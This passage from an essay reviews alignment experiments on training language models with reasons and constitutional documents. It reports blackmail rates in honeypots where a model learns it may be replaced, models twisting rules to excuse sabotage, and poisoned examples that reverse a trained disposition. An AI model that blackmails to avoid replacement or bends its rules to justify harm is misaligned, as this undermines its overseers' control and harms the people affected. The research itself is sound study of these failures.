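The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a procedure to measure its effect. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the advice hardly helped. Leaving out the step in which Claude improved the users' questions raised misbehaviour only to 2%.

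Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The ablation doesn't quite show this, because a rewrite can change the recommendation and the tone as well as the reasons. The comparison between 15% and 3% is better evidence, since the assistant resisted temptation in both sets. The researchers also got similar results when the sets they compared were trimmed to equal numbers of transcripts. But the instructions could have changed more than the reasoning. In one response, the assistant planned to state its objections openly and use the proper channels, and the model might have learned this habit without learning why it is good.

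### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed it, sometimes critically. They added stories about AIs that behave admirably, which describe what the AI is thinking as it handles criticism or sets a boundary. After training on these documents and some ordinary conversations, a model blackmailed people in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

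A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it, much as the Catholic expert could explain Rabbinical law without living by it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less. These models had trained on different amounts of text, however, and more text might improve memory and behaviour largely independently.

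Kutasov and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Their models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap remained after training on high-quality answers about values, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model, showed it. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has learned about. Wording can affect a model's answers for many reasons, so the gap doesn't prove that the model holds none of Claude's values. But one would expect such a gap if the model had learned some of them only as facts about Claude.

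### The same cheeses for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether reasons change what a model learns from examples. They added a stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and the final training on conversations. In it, the model trains on documents that discuss the behaviour its developers want, which is described in a model spec, and the reasons for that behaviour.

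In the simplest experiment, one model first trained on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, to a concern for affordability. Another trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to an attachment to America. Both then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses these preferences. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

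The manager could run the same experiment by training two assistants on the same examples of faulty goods being taken off the shelf, with one also training on documents about burns and the other on documents about lawsuits. If they learn as Li and colleagues' models did, only the first will protect a buyer who could never sue. A justification can therefore determine which value a model learns when the examples fit more than one.

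Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots in which an AI discovers that the company may replace it. Their documents explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The documents and ordinary conversations together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

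For comparison, Li and colleagues used part of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on examples of reasoning about its spec before answering. The two models trained this way misbehaved 48% and 14% of the time. Both methods give the model reasons, so the comparison shows only that supplying some of those reasons in documents beforehand helped. In Qwen3-32B, this advantage also disappeared with enough examples of reasoning.

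Li and colleagues came closer to comparing reasons with mere orders by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules to match the second's length. The explanations and the extra rules both reduced misbehaviour.

The explanations did reduce how often models twisted their own rules to excuse harm, as an assistant might if it sabotaged a rival's shop in the name of protecting customers from faulty goods. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose may therefore make models less likely to misuse it, though more detailed rules have some of the same effect.

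### Checks by other researchers

Anthropic had an interest in these results. Its researchers developed the methods in the Claude experiments, generated the training data with their own models and chose the tests. Li's team also worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations. They add that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the tests for blackmail and similar conduct doesn't guarantee the model is safe, and that other laboratories may get different results.

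Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models from different families. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To show that the reasons had changed what the model learned from the examples, one has to compare four versions of it:

(documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

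Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% with only the documents, 42% with only the cheese conversations, and 62% with both. The documents add 20 points with or without the cheese conversations, so the difference between the two effects is zero. The reasons in the documents affected the model's answers, but not by changing how it interpreted the cheese conversations. If the model trained on both reached 75%, the documents would add 33 points with the conversations and 20 without them, a difference of 13 points.

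Each of the six models was tested for such an effect on affordability and on America. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect only for America, and the Mistral model only for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They ran each version only once and couldn't obtain all the original data, so their results give reason to doubt the neat version of the cheese result but don't refute it.

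The results on misbehaviour held up better. When Baines and colleagues retested the Qwen models that Li and colleagues had released, the models misbehaved about 3% and 11% of the time, close to the original figures. They then trained new versions of Qwen2.5-32B. When they replaced 2% of the good examples with bad ones, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, while without the documents it reached 65%. So the documents gave some protection, but at 20% bad examples the model misbehaved about as often as one with none of this training.

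Baines and colleagues also built their own test, in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter. Under the Charter, each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules to break ties. All the models then saw examples in which both policies lead to the same choice of crew. When the two policies later conflicted, one model that had trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time.

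The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that the dispatcher put profit before the Charter, and the figure fell to 13%. But in conversation, this model endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Similarly, the indifferent assistant agrees that it shouldn't sell the heater and then sells it.

The Charter also contained two rules that the examples never demonstrated. Training on the documents raised one model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked cases of the two rules with general descriptions. The models seemed to need cases showing what to do (Aristotle's "the that") as well as reasons for doing it ("the because").

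These experiments mostly used a single artificial setting. Baines and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic may have better methods than the published ones. They also mention that Cho and colleagues found that training on constitutional documents helped in several settings, but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure.

### Drawing out what human writing taught

One explanation of the successes is that the reasons drew out a concern the model had already learned from human writing. If so, a small amount of the right material should have large effects, even in situations that look quite different from the training examples. Familiar values should also be easier to teach than strange ones, and the method should fail with a model whose pretraining included little about morality.

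The advice experiment fits this well. Training on just 3 million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's conduct when its own survival was at stake. Claude wrote that advice itself, so it could already produce good moral reasons when researchers asked for them and showed it the constitution, but it needed to learn to use such reasons without being asked.

But a model can produce reasons for caring without caring. Human writing includes the words of con men as well as nurses, so a model that learns to predict both learns about callousness as well as concern. If this were enough to make it care about strangers, it would also be enough to make it indifferent to them. Pretraining seems instead to enable a model to continue a story as many different characters, and later training seems to make some of them more likely. That would also explain why the AI's name mattered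 in the honeypots.

On this account, the model didn't already hold the value in the ordinary sense, because it had no lasting disposition to act on it. Pretraining taught it what caring people do and why. The indifferent assistant understood this too, but that wasn't enough to make it spare the buyer. Unlike the assistant, the model received further training, which can turn something a model is able to do into something it usually does.

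### Arbitrary reasons

Training on reasons may only instill dispositions, as a drill would. If so, bad reasons should work about as well as good ones, as long as they are equally clear and the model sees them equally often. A few contrary examples might also undo the effect without any counterargument.

In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues chose whether to explain a preference for cream cheese by affordability or by patriotism, and each model tended to generalize from the explanation it was given. Nothing about cream cheese makes affordability the better explanation, and the researchers could presumably have supplied a worse one. Someone open to persuasion might ask why it should matter that a thing is American, but the training didn't depend on the answer.

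A defender of the first explanation can reply that affordability and patriotism are both common in human writing, so the documents might only have drawn out one familiar attitude rather than another. The Charter results are harder to explain this way. Fairness is a familiar idea, but it's unlikely that any model already had a disposition to compare how long crews had waited since their last voyage, or to apply the tie-breakers in the Charter's order. Charter-trained models followed these rules, which suggests that training can install at least a specific disposition. The disposition was probably shallow, since just 164 examples reversed it, though people can also abandon a principle after watching a few colleagues ignore it.

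OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results that neither explanation predicts very well. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Many of the documents explained why the AI made its choice. After further training in reasoning, the two models still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but they mostly behaved alike in ordinary conversations and when using tools. The model trained on bad behaviour did better on one test of concern for human well-being.

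In conversation, both models did at least as well as a third model trained on neither set of documents. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, part of the benefit of documents about values may have little to do with the reasons in them. But the documents were stories about AIs in general, not explanations of a particular model's constitution, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual safety training.

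Rewarding good behavior can also produce broad improvements. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and lasted under adversarial pressure. Better behavior in new situations therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation persuaded the model.

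### Was the model persuaded?

A model persuaded of a value would adopt it because the reasons supported it. Good reasons should then work better than bad ones of the same length, and the model should revise that value when someone shows that a reason is false. Its actions should also match its stated values.

The best evidence for persuasion comes from how models reasoned after training. In the blackmail scenario, a model trained on the advice went through its options and rejected blackmail because it would violate Kyle's privacy and manipulate him. It concluded that it should let the company replace it. The explanations that stopped models from twisting their rules also seem to have worked through their content, since someone who understands why a shop withdraws faulty heaters can see that the rule doesn't justify sabotage.

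However, a model's stated reasoning may not determine its action. Baines and colleagues trained some Charter models further with reinforcement learning and read the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. The models often discussed the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

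A result in Kutasov and colleagues' appendix is also hard to reconcile with persuasion. One instruction they tested tells the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, and they report that placing it before examples of good behaviour during training reduces later misbehaviour even more. If the instruction worked by persuasion, it should encourage misbehaviour, but it makes sense as part of a drill because the model has to learn to behave well in spite of it.

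So there is little sign that these models were persuaded during training, but they may still respond to reasons afterwards. Railton objected to Korsgaard that a person can act for a reason even if conditioning made him responsive to it, and the same may be true of a model. If the risk of a burn now leads the assistant to withhold the heater, that risk can be its reason for doing so, however it came to respond that way.

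One could test this by changing the facts. An assistant that responds to the burn should sell the heater once someone has repaired it, and should withhold a kettle that nobody mentioned in training. Baines and colleagues did something similar by varying how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Without contrary examples, the model kept choosing the Charter's crew as the price rose. After the 164 contrary examples, it became less likely to choose that crew as the price rose. The examples had changed how much price affected its choices, which one couldn't have learned by asking the model what it valued.

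The present evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations. Pretraining gives a model a detailed understanding of human values and the reasons people give for them. Further training then makes the model more disposed to act on some of these values, and can also dispose it to follow rules it had not seen before. Reasons seem to help mainly by showing how to extend the examples to new cases.

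### The missing controls

Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. The simpler one would compare good justifications with bad ones. The two sets of responses would recommend the same actions and match in length and fluency, but one would give irrelevant reasons, such as "Don't sell the heater, because the box is blue." If both sets improved behaviour equally in new situations, the quality of the reasons wouldn't matter, and the case for persuasion would be very weak.

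No comparison so far has tested good justifications against bad ones. One compared explanations with extra rules of the same length, and OpenAI's documents varied how the AIs behaved, not how well they justified it. Even if good justifications worked better, this might be because they resemble what the model learned in pretraining. For example, people rarely refuse to sell a heater because of the colour of its box, so a model would have little to connect that reason to. The experiment could therefore more easily provide evidence against persuasion than establish that it happened.

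The other experiment would give good reasons to a model that had seen very little moral writing. If the reasons made it protect strangers in new situations, they couldn't merely have drawn out a concern it had already learned from people. But such a model would be hard to build, because moral judgments turn up in almost everything people write, including product reviews. A developer who removed them all would probably also remove most of what the model could learn about pain. If the model then kept selling the heater, it might not care about burns, or it might not know why anyone would mind them.
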